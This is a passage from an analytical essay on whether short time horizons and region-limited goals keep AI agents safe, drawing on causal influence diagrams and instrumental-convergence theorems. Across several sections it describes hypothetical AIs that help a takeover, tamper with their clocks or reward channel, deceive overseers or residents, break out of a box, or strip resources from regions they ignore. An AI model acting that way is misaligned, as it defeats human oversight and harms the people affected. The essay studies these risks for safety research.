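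Demski's example of this uses Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave an open box containing a smaller prize. If the game is repeated at long enough intervals, an agent that follows causal decision theory and discounts the future takes both boxes each time. But it would prefer its later selves to take only the closed box, and would commit them to doing so if it could.

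A short enough horizon removes much of an agent's reason to bind its later selves. In the button game, doing so helps only those later selves, whose rewards the agent doesn't count. It would need some benefit within its own horizon, such as a reward by one o'clock from a predictor that inspects its code at noon. Causal decision theory and a one-step horizon together therefore rule out the button pact, but not every case in which an agent is rewarded for changing its mind. With longer, overlapping horizons, the agent's selves at neighboring decision points care about some of the same rewards, so they can have ordinary causal reasons to help or constrain each other. It is then much harder to say where a chain of such arrangements would end.

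*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes building the restriction into the agent's reasoning. An LCDT agent assumes that its choice can't affect what any other agent decides, including its own later selves. It therefore has no reason to manipulate people. But the assumption gives it a false picture of any situation in which people respond to it, and someone has to specify which parts of the world count as agents.

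In a comment under Demski's post, Hubinger went further and asked for a goal that concerns only the agent's output and ignores everything the output causes. Demski replied that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs, by scoring each output on its expected results. Hubinger agreed but said that the score must not be calculated from those results. An agent with such a goal would have nothing to trade between decision points, but nobody in the exchange explained how to train one.

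### Agents that don't know what time it is

Suppose instead that pressing the button lowers the payoff of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10 percent chance of being past step 1,000 won't press it, even if it is perfectly selfish and considers only what its action causes, because it may be one of the agents harmed.

Suppose the designer knows that this is step 3, so the penalty is far beyond the horizon in the designer's diagram. In the agent's diagram, the penalty may come at the current step. The third premise is therefore false of the agent's diagram, even though it is true of the designer's, and the agent acts on its own diagram. Anyone who relies on the time-order argument needs to know what the agent believes about the date.

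*Open Problems with Myopia* also describes a case like the seller's forecast, except that the agent may be inside the forecast. The STOP button gives the agent +1 and ends everything, while the DEFERENCE button gives it −1 and gives the previous episode's agent +10. Taken literally, the +10 reward would break the rule against backward causes. It doesn't if the earlier agent simulates its successor first and lets it exist only if it would defer. An agent facing the buttons can't be sure it isn't the simulation, so it may defer to its past self.

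A short-horizon agent might also help with an AI takeover if it doubts that its world is real. Suppose that misaligned AIs take over one day and then run many simulations of today, in which they quickly reward any AI that helps with the takeover. An AI that thinks it is probably in one of these simulations has a short-term reason to help, and if it is wrong, it has helped with a real takeover. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023) and finds it highly speculative. It relies on contested assumptions about how such agents reason, and it requires them to conclude that misaligned AIs are running the simulation, when humans could just as well be doing so. The second objection seems strong, because simulators who opposed a takeover would reward AIs for not helping.

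Training an agent to always be sure who it is would not be enough because, as a commenter on Xu and Hubinger's post observed, the agent could be sure that it is in a simulation. The designer would have to make it believe specifically that it lives in the original world, and the commenter doubted that anyone can yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely.

### Clocks and the ends of episodes

Carl Shulman, who writes about AI risk, has suggested that an AI might find ways to stop and start its own internal clock. Carlsmith cites this possibility as a weakness of short-term goals.

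Suppose the greenhouse grows ten grams of fruit an hour, and the program's score is the amount grown between noon and when its clock reads 1:00. If the program freezes the clock at 12:59 for ten days, it scores about 2,400 grams instead of 10. During those ten days, it has a reason to care about gas contracts, the weather, and anyone who might restart the clock. The program can also have a reason to move the clock forward. If its score is the amount of fruit on the vines when the clock reads 1:00, and hail is due at 12:50, it does better by setting the clock to 1:00 at 12:45.

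The third premise fails here because utility depends on events up to a moment that the program chooses, not because any effect travels backward in time. The camera trick in MONA's box-pushing world works the same way.

A goal about the fruit at the *actual* time of one o'clock doesn't have this weakness. The program would gain nothing by freezing the clock and would benefit from an accurate one for planning. *Scheming AIs* similarly distinguishes two kinds of reward-seeking model. One aims to score well by the 2023 scoring process, even if that process later changes. The other aims to score well by whatever process people actually use, so it has a reason to predict changes to the process and perhaps to cause some. Carlsmith expects training to favor the second kind, because a model that still aims at last year's process loses reward this year. If training similarly favors goals tied to the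 clock's reading, a goal tied to true time would be safer but harder to instill.

An agent may also have reason to influence whether its episode is scored. If developers score only some episodes, a model that wants to actually receive reward may try to get its own episode selected, while a model that only wants to do well if its episode is selected has no reason to influence the selection.

The boundary of an episode can also be unclear without anyone tampering with it. Redwood Research argues that the danger from a reward-seeking AI depends heavily on how big an episode it believes it is in. An AI whose task is to advance the frontier of AI capabilities has far more opportunity to carry out a large plot than one whose task is to improve one part of training on a small budget. Developers might also keep training an AI while it is in use, and score each action by its estimated contribution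 to the success of the whole deployment. The AI might then treat the deployment as one long episode, which would give it an incentive to undermine oversight through many separate actions. Whether a learned goal stops at the end of an episode at all depends on training.

### Influence that is over before the horizon

A one-hour horizon doesn't protect a person from an agent that can get everything it wants from them within the hour. The agent still has a reason to seek influence over the person, because both the influence and the payoff come before the hour is up. *Scheming AIs* points out that a model that cares only about the current episode can still pretend to be harmless until the episode ends, if people would otherwise shut it down partway through. In a long episode, this can look much like long-term scheming.

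An agent that cares about only one step can still gain by influencing what happens within that step. Demski notes that a one-step predictor can still favor self-fulfilling prophecies. If it announces at noon that a bank will fail, customers rush to withdraw their money, the bank shuts at two, and the prediction scores well at five. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that works for an overseer's approval and proposes to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. The overseer may be won over by reading the draft, but can't judge its effect on other readers without reading it. Hiding part of an action to protect the overseer's judgment therefore also leaves them with less information for evaluating it.

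Carroll and colleagues found three ways in which the length of the horizon changes an AI's incentives to influence people. In their model, a person scores each of the AI's actions according to their state of mind at the time, which the AI's actions can change. They define an incentive for influence as existing if every optimal policy makes the person's state of mind develop differently than it would if the AI did nothing. This definition is broader than that of a control incentive because it includes side effects.

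A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes *N* steps, a system trained with a horizon shorter than *N* steps can't do it within that horizon.

A longer horizon also gives an agent more time to benefit from influencing someone. In one example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy post at −100 and each later one at +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so converting him is worthwhile only if the horizon is at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where one irreversible change of mind is possible and actions have deterministic results. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, influence is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon, because the loss from changing someone's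 mind occurs once and the gain recurs at every step.

The third effect is in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can give an agent a reason to avoid influencing people. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust the site less later, so it is optimal with a horizon of one step. With a longer horizon, it is optimal only at the last step, when the loss of trust can no longer affect the agent's reward. The one-step system has no control incentive on the user's loss of trust, which is a side effect that comes after its horizon, so it has no reason to avoid it. But if the person gives the score *after* the action has changed them, even a one-step system has a direct reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues see some of this in the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, which can reward a model for winning over its raters by flattering them, sounding authoritative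 or hiding information.

The effects can combine so that only middling horizons create the incentive. In one of their constructed examples, an AI that leaves the person alone earns 1 at every step. An AI that influences them earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, one less each time. With a horizon of one step, the influence is impossible. After that, the totals are:

| Horizon in steps | With influence | Without influence |
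|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is the better policy only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A designer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 for safety would create an incentive that was absent before, and would have to cut it to 5 to remove that incentive. The numbers are artificial, but a real system may offer many kinds of influence, each with its own range of horizons. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to get rid of clickbait, and that this worked. They also point out that a horizon long enough to remove the incentive for clickbait may be long enough for a system to learn to get users addicted.

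## How outside variables carry an agent's influence back into its domain

Suppose the greenhouse program has a domain-local goal, which counts only the tomatoes in its own greenhouse and has no deadline. To show that it has no reason to control anything outside, we could try to copy the argument for a horizon:

1. Every variable is either inside the domain or outside it.
2. No arrow runs from an outside variable to an inside one.
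3. Utility depends only on variables inside the domain.

The first and third premises are true by definition, but the second is false of any working greenhouse, because gas, electricity and the owner all come in from outside. If the second were also true, no path from an outside variable would reach utility, and the program would have no control incentive on anything outside the greenhouse.

The corresponding premise in the argument about time, that no arrow runs backward in time, holds in every diagram. No similar rule prevents events outside a place from affecting what happens inside it. Confining the goal to the greenhouse deletes every arrow that runs directly from an outside variable to utility. The arrows from outside variables to inside ones remain, because they depend on pipes, cables and people, which rewriting the goal doesn't change.

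### A path out and back

Take five time steps, with one variable inside the greenhouse and one outside it at each step. *In*ₜ is the condition of the greenhouse at step *t*, and *Out*ₜ is the condition of everything else. The program makes one decision, *A*, at the first step, and it can act only on the greenhouse. The arrows are:

- *A* → *In*₁, because the program runs the lamps and vents.
- *In*ₜ → *In*ₜ₊₁ and *Out*ₜ → *Out*ₜ₊₁, because conditions carry over.
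- *In*ₜ → *Out*ₜ₊₁, because the greenhouse affects its surroundings.
- *Out*ₜ → *In*ₜ₊₁, because the surroundings affect the greenhouse.
- *In*ₜ → utility at every step, because tomatoes count whenever they exist.

The shortest path through the outside is

*A* → *In*₁ → *Out*₂ → *In*₃ → utility.

For example, suppose the program leaves the lamps on all night, the light keeps a neighbor awake, and the neighbor cuts the power cable. The program can't act directly on anything outside the glass, but the path test still allows for a control incentive on the neighbor's temper. If the program can also send email, an arrow from *A* to *Out*₁ gives it a shorter path.

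Without email, the decision can't affect *Out*₁, so the program has no control incentive on it. It has none on *Out*₅ either, because *Out*₅ would first affect the greenhouse at step 6, after the last step that counts. The program can have a control incentive on *Out*₂, *Out*₃ and *Out*₄.

The *crossing time* is the time an effect needs to pass from the outside into the domain, which is one step here. With a crossing time of *k* steps and a last step that counts, *H*, an outside variable at step *t* is too late to matter only when *t* + *k* is greater than *H*. If the goal has no last step, this never happens. Suppose nothing outside could affect the greenhouse in less than a week, and the greenhouse will stand for thirty years. Time order then rules out incentives only on what happens outside during the last week.

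### Loops and what unrolling keeps

A diagram that ignores time squeezes these ten variables into two, with an arrow each way:

inside ⇄ outside

*One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a tutorial on finding causes in data collected over time, calls this kind of drawing a *summary graph*. A summary graph shows which variables affect which others but leaves out the delays, and it can contain loops. A *full graph*, which has a separate node for every variable at every time, can't contain loops, and neither can a causal influence diagram.

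The usual remedy is to unroll the loop in time. Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs*, illustrate this with sleep and coffee. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows never form a loop.) Sleep affects how much coffee people drink, and coffee affects how they sleep later. If "sleep" means average sleep over the whole period, arrows run both ways between sleep and coffee. Splitting sleep into two variables gives

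sleep before → coffee → sleep after.

The unrolled diagram has no loops, but sleep still affects later sleep through coffee. In the same way, the loop between the greenhouse and its surroundings becomes the path from *In*₁ through *Out*₂ to *In*₃. Unrolling changes how the diagram shows the influence but doesn't change the agent's incentive.

This works only if each trip around the loop takes some time. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) models materials in which damage reduces stress and stress drives further damage, and it likewise requires every loop to include at least one time lag. Reisach and colleagues warn that fast interactions, such as those between stock prices, may be hard to unroll into a meaningful diagram.

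If a designer removes the loop by deleting the arrow that seems less important, and that arrow runs from the surroundings to the greenhouse, the path test will find no control incentive on the surroundings. The agent can still have that incentive, because the neighbor can still cut the cable.

Reisach and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a pair of variables may form no loop. *Time-acyclicity* means that the last moment of one variable always comes before the first moment of the other. *Effect-acyclicity* means that the timing would allow a loop but the necessary effects are absent, and they point out that this stronger assumption needs its own justification. Time-acyclicity holds between everything up to one o'clock and everything after it. The greenhouse and the town exist side by side for years, so only a missing effect could prevent a loop between them, and someone has to check that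 it is missing.

Sometimes the check is easy, as in Reisach and colleagues' example of solar flares, which can cause power outages but are never caused by them.

### Four kinds of boundary

Effects can cross a domain's boundary inward only, outward only, in both directions, or not at all. Outward effects here include any direct effects of the agent's decision outside the domain.

| Effects that cross | Example | Possible reason to control the outside? |
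|---|---|---|
| None | Two rovers on separate routes, each with its own score | No |
| Inward only | Sunlight that warms the greenhouse | No |
| Outward only | Lamplight that falls on an empty field | No |
| Out and back | A gas supplier that answers the program's emails | Yes |

Under the path test, an agent has no incentive to control variables outside its domain if effects cross the domain's boundary in only one direction. If they only run inward, the agent's decision can't affect the outside variables, and if they only run outward, those variables can't affect its utility.

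An agent has an incentive to control something outside its domain only if a single causal path runs from the domain to that thing and back. Warm air leaves the greenhouse through the vents and sunlight comes in through the glass, so effects cross both ways. But the warm air doesn't affect the sun, so the program has no reason to control the air outside to get more sunlight. It may still have a reason to read the weather forecast, since an agent can gain by learning about things it can't control.

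*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) discusses Mars rovers whose routes keep them from affecting each other's movements. Suppose two such rovers pass on opposite sides of a canyon, and each earns a bonus if both take a picture, because two views allow a better 3D reconstruction. Each rover's score now depends partly on the other's picture, so its goal is no longer domain-local. It still has no control incentive on that picture, because it cannot affect whether the other rover takes it.

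### A reservoir on a river

Suppose an agent controls the gates of an upstream reservoir, and its utility is the amount of water in the reservoir in every future month. The river runs from the gates past some fields and a town. If nothing downstream can affect the reservoir, this structure guarantees that the agent has no control incentive on the fields or the town, however long the time horizon.

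The agent also has no reason to spare the town. It keeps the gates shut, the river dries up, and the town runs out of water. In the terms of *The Reasons that Agents Act*, the agent doesn't intend the drought.

Now suppose the residents can complain to a council that has the power to open the gates:

gates → river → residents' anger → council → reservoir

Say the reservoir holds 100 units of water. If the river runs dry, there is a one in two chance that the residents get angry enough for the council to step in and drain 40 units. The agent could prevent this by releasing 10 units, which keeps the river flowing. It could also sell 2 units to pay for a campaign that blames the drought on the weather, and we can assume that everybody believes it. On average, the agent ends up with:

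- 80 units if it keeps the gates shut and does nothing else (100 − ½ × 40)
- 90 units if it releases enough water for the town
- 98 units if it keeps the gates shut and runs the campaign

Without the campaign, the residents' power over the gates protects them because the agent's best choice is to give them water, but adding the campaign means the same power gives the agent a reason to deceive them. The diagram shows that the agent may have a reason to control their anger, but not whether it will do so by treating them well.

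Water flows only downhill, but salmon, trucks, electricity and money can all travel upstream. Anyone who relies on the river's direction to limit an agent's influence has to check each of these, and check again whenever somebody builds a road. The river's direction also doesn't protect what is upstream from an agent that cares only about the fields downstream. That agent has a strong reason to control the upstream gates, if it can reach them, because the water it needs comes from there.

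The reservoir agent's guarantee, like a time horizon's, depends on effects running in one direction. Events after a horizon cannot affect events before it. In space, however, effects run in one direction only in some places, and often only until someone finds a way for them to travel back.

### Common routes back

Most machines depend on their surroundings in ways that open several routes back into the domain. For the greenhouse program, four of them are:

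- email → supplier → gas → tomatoes
- email → rival's plans for the land → greenhouse → tomatoes
- reports → owner's opinion → off switch → tomatoes
- message to an administrator → recorded count → score

The first route is through supplies, since the program may have a reason to haggle with its gas supplier, keep it solvent or deceive it, whichever gets the most gas for the money.

Outside variables can also threaten the greenhouse. A rival may want to build on the land, or a neighbor's diseased crop may infect the tomatoes. The program can therefore have a reason to influence such variables even if they supply nothing useful.

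The third route runs through people who can switch the program off, change its goal or sell the greenhouse. It is harder to avoid than the others, because a designer who wants to keep control of the program has to let people affect it. If the program can influence those people, its influence can leave its domain and return through them.

The fourth is the *reward channel*, the sensors, computers and people that turn events into the agent's score. Russell hypothesized that an advanced AI would try to manipulate its objective function or its overseer, and Everitt and colleagues describe this as a control incentive on one or the other. How influence returns through this channel depends on what the goal counts. If the goal is to grow actual tomatoes, a forged count is useful only if somebody acts on it, for example by buying more lamps. If the goal is a high recorded count, the record is itself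 part of the agent's domain. A designer who thought the domain ended at the greenhouse glass is then mistaken, because the record is on a server in another city.

### Influence-based abstraction

Engineers have to account for the same arrows when they want to control one part of a large system without simulating all of it. Oliehoek and colleagues developed a method for this called *influence-based abstraction*. Their agent's rewards and observations depend only on a set of local variables, so its goal is domain-local. These variables need not describe things near the agent. For example, when two robots search a house, whether either has found the target is a local variable for both.

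Variables left out of the model can still affect the local ones. An *influence source* is an outside variable, or another agent's action, that directly affects a local variable. In one example, a Mars rover travels toward a goal, and a satellite may send it a route plan. The rover's local variables include whether it has a plan, and the satellite's decision to send one is the influence source. The satellite's battery affects the rover only through that decision. If the rover can predict the decision as well as its own history allows, it doesn't need to model the battery.

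Let *x* be the present local state, *a* the agent's action and *u* the value of the influence sources. In the simplest case, the probability of the next local state *x*′ is

Σᵤ P(*x*′ | *x*, *a*, *u*) · *I*(*u* | *d*).

For each possible value of the sources, the agent works out how likely *x*′ would be, multiplies that by the probability *I*(*u* | *d*) of the value, and adds up the results. Here *d* is the part of the agent's local history that helps predict the sources, with enough detail that remembering more would not improve the prediction. For the rover, *d* is the history of whether it has had a plan. Since it never loses a plan once it has one, it only needs to remember when the plan arrived.

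Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the best policy in this small model achieves the same value as the best policy in the full one. They first show that every pair of present and next local states has the same probability in both models. Rewards and observations depend only on local states, so they are also the same in both. The proof then works backward from the last step, where the best achievable values are equal because the immediate rewards are equal. At each earlier step, the value is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next step, and both terms are the same in the two models.

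The small model must include the influence sources, *u*, because without them the present local state and the agent's action don't determine the probability of each next state. An exact local planner therefore has to model the places where the outside affects its domain, even though it places no value on anything outside.

Calculating *I* exactly is usually impractical, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, limit how much an agent can lose by using an estimate instead. The loss is at most

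2*h*²*R*ε,

where *h* is the number of steps, *R* is the largest size of a reward, and ε is the largest error in the estimate, measured by adding up the differences in probability over all values of the sources.

Suppose each reward is between −1 and 1, and ε is 0.01. Over 10 steps, the agent can lose at most 2, while the best and worst possible totals differ by 20. Over 100 steps, the bound on the loss is 200, which equals the difference between the best and worst possible totals, so it guarantees nothing. To keep the same bound over ten times as many steps, the agent needs an estimate with one hundredth of the error.

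Suau, He and colleagues (2022), in *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators*, measured how a poor model of the outside affects an agent's training. They simulated a grid of 25 road intersections and trained an agent to control the traffic lights at one of them, rewarding it for the speed of the cars there. The influence sources were four yes-or-no variables, one for each incoming lane, that recorded whether a car was arriving. An agent trained in a simulation of only its own intersection, with a learned predictor of these arrivals, did as well as one trained on the whole grid and took about a third of the time. With an untrained predictor, the agent did much worse.

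In a similar test, 36 robots collected items in a warehouse where neighboring robots shared some of the shelves. A robot that trained with an untrained predictor still did reasonably well because it could learn the basic way of collecting items. Ignoring outside variables therefore hurts performance more in some tasks than in others.

Neither experiment shows that the agents had a reason to control the outside. Suau and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions don't affect the local variables it uses to predict the influence sources, the relation between those variables and the sources stays the same under any policy. They think both of their environments nearly fit this case, which would mean that influence in them runs mostly inward. The traffic agent, for example, needs to predict the cars that arrive but has little control over them.

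When an agent does have such power, the small model includes it. In the greenhouse, the gas price is an influence source, and the program's record of its own emails can be part of *d*. If *I* assigns a high probability to a low price after the program has haggled, the best plan in the small model is to haggle, even though no variable in that model represents the supplier. By the theorem of Oliehoek and colleagues, this plan earns as much as the best plan of a program that simulates the supplier in full. An agent therefore still has a reason to control the outside when its model leaves the outside out, as long as the model still predicts accurately.

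### An early proposal for a region-limited goal

Commenters on a forum debated the same problem in 2012, under Stuart Armstrong's post *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Armstrong wanted an AI that does a small job without changing much else. He proposed penalizing it for the difference between the world in which it runs and one in which a random event erases its code first. Much of the discussion concerned Clippy, an imaginary AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

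One suggestion was to penalize Clippy for the usable energy it spends. A commenter replied that if the penalty covered all the energy in the universe, Clippy would take over the universe to stop anyone else from using it. If the penalty covered only a limited system, Clippy would have a reason to steal resources from elsewhere, which would be an example of the supplies route.

Another suggestion was to have the AI care only about the region it works in and that region's boundaries. Its proposer expected that if Clippy weren't responsible for what other people do, it would be much less interested in controlling them and might see them as an easy source of help. This is partly right. Such a goal removes the direct arrow from other people's energy use to Clippy's utility, and with it one reason to stop them, but it leaves the arrows from those people to the region.

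A critic objected that if the utility function leaves out the rest of the universe, the AI "has no incentive not to replace it with more computing power". The AI could use the extra computers to find better ways of improving its region:

outside matter → computers → better plans → region

The proposer answered that the boundary conditions were meant to prevent this. The AI could follow a rule against trusting any computation done outside its region, which would make outside computers useless to it. The critic replied that this still seemed very dangerous, because an AI with no reason to preserve things beyond the boundary would destroy some of them by default. For example, it might build self-replicating nanobots and control them only inside its region.

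The boundary rule answers the objection about computing power if the AI follows it. But the AI could still have an incentive to acquire outside matter for fuel or protection. The nanobots are a different problem because they are a side effect, like the drought below the reservoir. They would remain a danger even if nothing outside could ever affect the region.

Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter described a plan that also limited time. The AI would work in an insulated box and be penalized for any change it caused outside the box during the next hour. After thirty minutes, its operators would destroy everything in the box except one short answer, which they would read only after the hour ended. Another commenter asked whether the penalty added anything, since the AI already wouldn't care about anything after the hour. The first replied that without the penalty, the AI might break out and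 kill everyone within the hour to secure its reward. An hour was long enough for the AI to change things outside the box and for those changes to affect what happened inside it.

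## Why an agent uses a region it does not care about

An agent can have a reason to interfere with a region just because the region contains something useful, even if nobody there threatens the agent, oversees it or knows that it exists. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of this case, partly to answer people who expected a powerful AI with no interest in humans to leave humans alone.

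### Regions connected only by resources

The model divides the universe into regions and time into steps. Region *i* has a state, *s*ᵢ. At each step the agent takes one action in every region, and a region's next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action there.

The agent also has a pool of resources, such as energy, machines and techniques, and can assign parts of it to different regions. The resources in a region determine which actions are possible there, and each action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The next pool consists of what the agent held back and what it got from the regions.

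Only the final state counts toward the agent's utility, which is a sum over the *n* regions:

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent is *indifferent* to region *i* if *U*ᵢ has the same value for every state the region could be in. An agent with a domain-local goal is indifferent to every region outside its domain.

The greenhouse program's neighbor could cut a cable, and its owner could sell the land. Nothing like that can happen in this model, because no region acts directly on another. A region can affect another only by changing what the agent has to work with:

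action outside → resources → action at home → state of home → utility

This is the supplies route, with every other route across the boundary removed. It gives an agent a sufficient reason by itself to control a region the agent doesn't care about.

### Null actions and lunches

The theorems use three terms for what an agent can get out of a region:

- A *null action* gives the agent no resources that it didn't put in.
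- A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action returns all the resources it used, and at least one action also produces something new.
- A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

The greenhouse program gets a cheap lunch if it sends a truck to the woods and the truck comes back with a load of firewood. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it borrows only resources that the plan leaves unused.

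Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare a "cheap lunch" to making solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. Their formal definition is stricter because it requires every action to return what it used. Making solar panels meets this definition only if one time step in the model is long enough for the panels to generate that energy.

### The three theorems

Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*. By Theorem 1, if a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes new resources from the region. The agent can add the lunch to that plan, and the plan stays optimal because the lunch returns everything it borrows and the agent doesn't care what happens to region *i*. A free lunch is compatible with every plan, so in that case the result holds whatever the agent values elsewhere.

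Theorem 1 shows only that the agent may take the resources. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which it will. Let *u* be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Let *b* be a plan for the other regions, and let *c* be a cheap lunch in region *i* that is compatible with *b*. If *c* supplies the extra resources that *b* needs, in time for *b* to use them, and

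*U*(*b*) > *u*,

then every optimal plan includes a non-null action in region *i*.

The proof combines *b* and *c* into one plan. Region *i* contributes a constant amount *k* to utility whatever happens there, so the combined plan has utility *U*(*b*) + *k*. A plan that takes only null actions in region *i* gets no new resources from it, so its utility is at most *u* from the other regions and at most *u* + *k* in total. This is less than *U*(*b*) + *k*, so such a plan can't be optimal. The same comparison works for any feasible use of the region that raises utility from the other regions above *u*, including building solar panels that take several steps to return the resources used to build them.

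Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares a little about region *i*. Let Δ*u*ᵢ be the difference in value, for the agent, between the region's best and worst states. If

*U*(*b*) > *u* + Δ*u*ᵢ,

every optimal plan still takes new resources from the region. Even if using the region turned its best state into its worst, the agent would gain more elsewhere than it lost there.

The theorems don't show how much an agent takes. Both felling a forest and picking up one fallen branch are non-null actions.

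### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means permanently disordered. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and gives the agent one unit of energy. It can also flip one bit in each region between 0 and 1, which uses one unit of energy. The agent wants 1s, and each region has a weight that sets how much a 1 there is worth.

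In a simple example, the home region has four bits at 0, and each 1 there is worth one point. The ignored region also has four bits, but they are worth nothing. The agent starts with no energy, and when it burns a bit, it can use the energy at the next step.

If the agent can't reach the ignored region, it has to burn home bits to flip other home bits. Its best score is 2, from burning two and flipping two. If it can reach the ignored region and has five steps, it can score 4 by burning one outside bit at each of the first four steps and flipping one home bit at each of the last four. Every plan that scores 4 burns all four outside bits, because all the home bits have to end as 1s and the agent can't use any of them as fuel.

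| Steps available | Best score, outside closed | Best score, outside open | Fewest outside bits burned by an optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

With one step, no outside bit can help the agent, because its energy arrives too late. With two or three steps, the agent can do just as well by burning home bits. It needs the outside for its best score only if it has at least four steps.

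The original example has no deadline, so the agent can always add more steps to its plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if each region has *m* bits and the other regions contain at least *m* zeros, every optimal plan burns all of the ignored region's bits or all but one. A plan that leaves two of them unburned can always be improved. If some bit elsewhere is still 0, the agent could burn one of the two and flip that bit. If no 0 is left elsewhere, the agent must have burned some of the other regions' bits, since the ignored region supplied at most *m* − 2 units of energy. It could have burned one of the two ignored bits instead and used the other, if necessary, to turn the bit it saved into a 1.

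A little concern for the outside may not stop the agent from burning it. In the same example, suppose the four outside bits all start at 1, and each is worth *w* to the agent as long as it stays at 1. With five steps, leaving them alone is worth 2 + 4*w*, and burning them all is worth 4. Theorem 3 applies when 4 is greater than 2 + 4*w*, which means *w* is below 0.5. At *w* = 0.4, the agent burns all four bits, although it would prefer to keep them if it could get the energy another way.

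At *w* = 0.6, the agent leaves the region's digits alone only because they are already as it wants them. If they had started as 0101, it would have burned the two 0s for fuel. People who lived in that region and liked the pattern 0101 would lose that pattern in both cases.

### What the model leaves out

The agent in this model always finds the best plan and acts on any gain, however small. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real machine can do this and that their model can't show when a more limited agent would start to strip other regions. They expect that a powerful agent that only approximates the best plan would probably do so if it could work out how.

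Working outside the region the agent cares about also takes no time away from working inside it, because the agent acts in every region at once. By contrast, Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

The biggest omission is the harm that conflict could do to the agent. In the model, people in a region can make extraction harder, so the agent may not have a cheap lunch there, but they can't attack its home or take resources it didn't bring into their region. Suppose that, in the five-step example, any attempt to use the outside has a probability *p* of starting a war that leaves the agent with a score of 0. Trying is then worth 4(1 − *p*) on average and staying at home is worth 2, so the agent does better by staying at home if *p* is above one half. The theorems therefore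 describe an agent strong enough, compared with whoever lives in the region, to ignore resistance.

### Trade and abundance

J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser argued that trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal, so a powerful AI would behave well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that their agent does trade, but only while trade gets it more than force would. Suppose the greenhouse program can gain 10 by buying gas, or 30 by seizing the supplier's tanks, minus whatever it loses in the fight. It will keep buying only while it would lose more than 20 by fighting. Trade is also a way of using a region, so the theorems still apply when the agent trades.

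Economists argue that trade benefits both sides even if one of them is better at making everything, but this doesn't show that the stronger side gains more from trading than from taking the other's land. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky works through a case with two countries that need hot dogs and buns. By trading, the more productive country cuts its work from 26 hours to 25, and the other from 50 to 45. Those savings are measured only against not trading. Yudkowsky points out that horses also had labor to offer, and people still sent them to glue factories after cars arrived.

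Frank Tipler objected that resources are so abundant in the universe that powerful agents would not need ours. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent can use both the asteroid belt and the Earth. Anyone who claims it would spare the Earth has to argue that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. They doubt this, since a square meter of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds on average about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. Yudkowsky adds that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, the same fraction as $77 out of $170 billion. Someone with $170 billion has no reason to give $77 to any particular stranger just because they could easily spare it.

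This is a good answer to the claim that abundance alone would protect us. But by Theorem 3, less concern is needed to outweigh a smaller gain. If taking the Earth's sunlight would add less than a billionth to an AI's utility, a concern worth a billionth would be enough for the AI to spare it. A commenter under the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* asks for numbers on how much an AI would gain by killing humans. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes a case in which the gain would be large. If several AIs were racing to build up industry and couldn't coordinate, any one of them might lose a substantial share of its resources by keeping humans alive. These amounts matter less for an agent with a domain-local goal, because its concern for the outside is exactly zero and any net gain is enough reason to use it.

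### Would anyone build such an agent?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds it plausible but unsurprising that an agent will use up what it doesn't care about. Thorstad gives the example of caring little for coffee beans and grinding them every morning, but objects to drawing conclusions about AI in general from this. In the Bit Universe, someone has to choose each region's weight, and human designers would presumably give a large weight to the region where humans live. Resources might then flow toward people instead of away from them.

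In the more recent paper, Thorstad uses the term *catastrophic underweighting* for an agent that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, and asks why we should expect anyone to build one. A domain-local goal is one possible reason. A designer who confines an agent's goal to a single greenhouse, hoping to make the agent safe, deliberately gives every other region zero weight.

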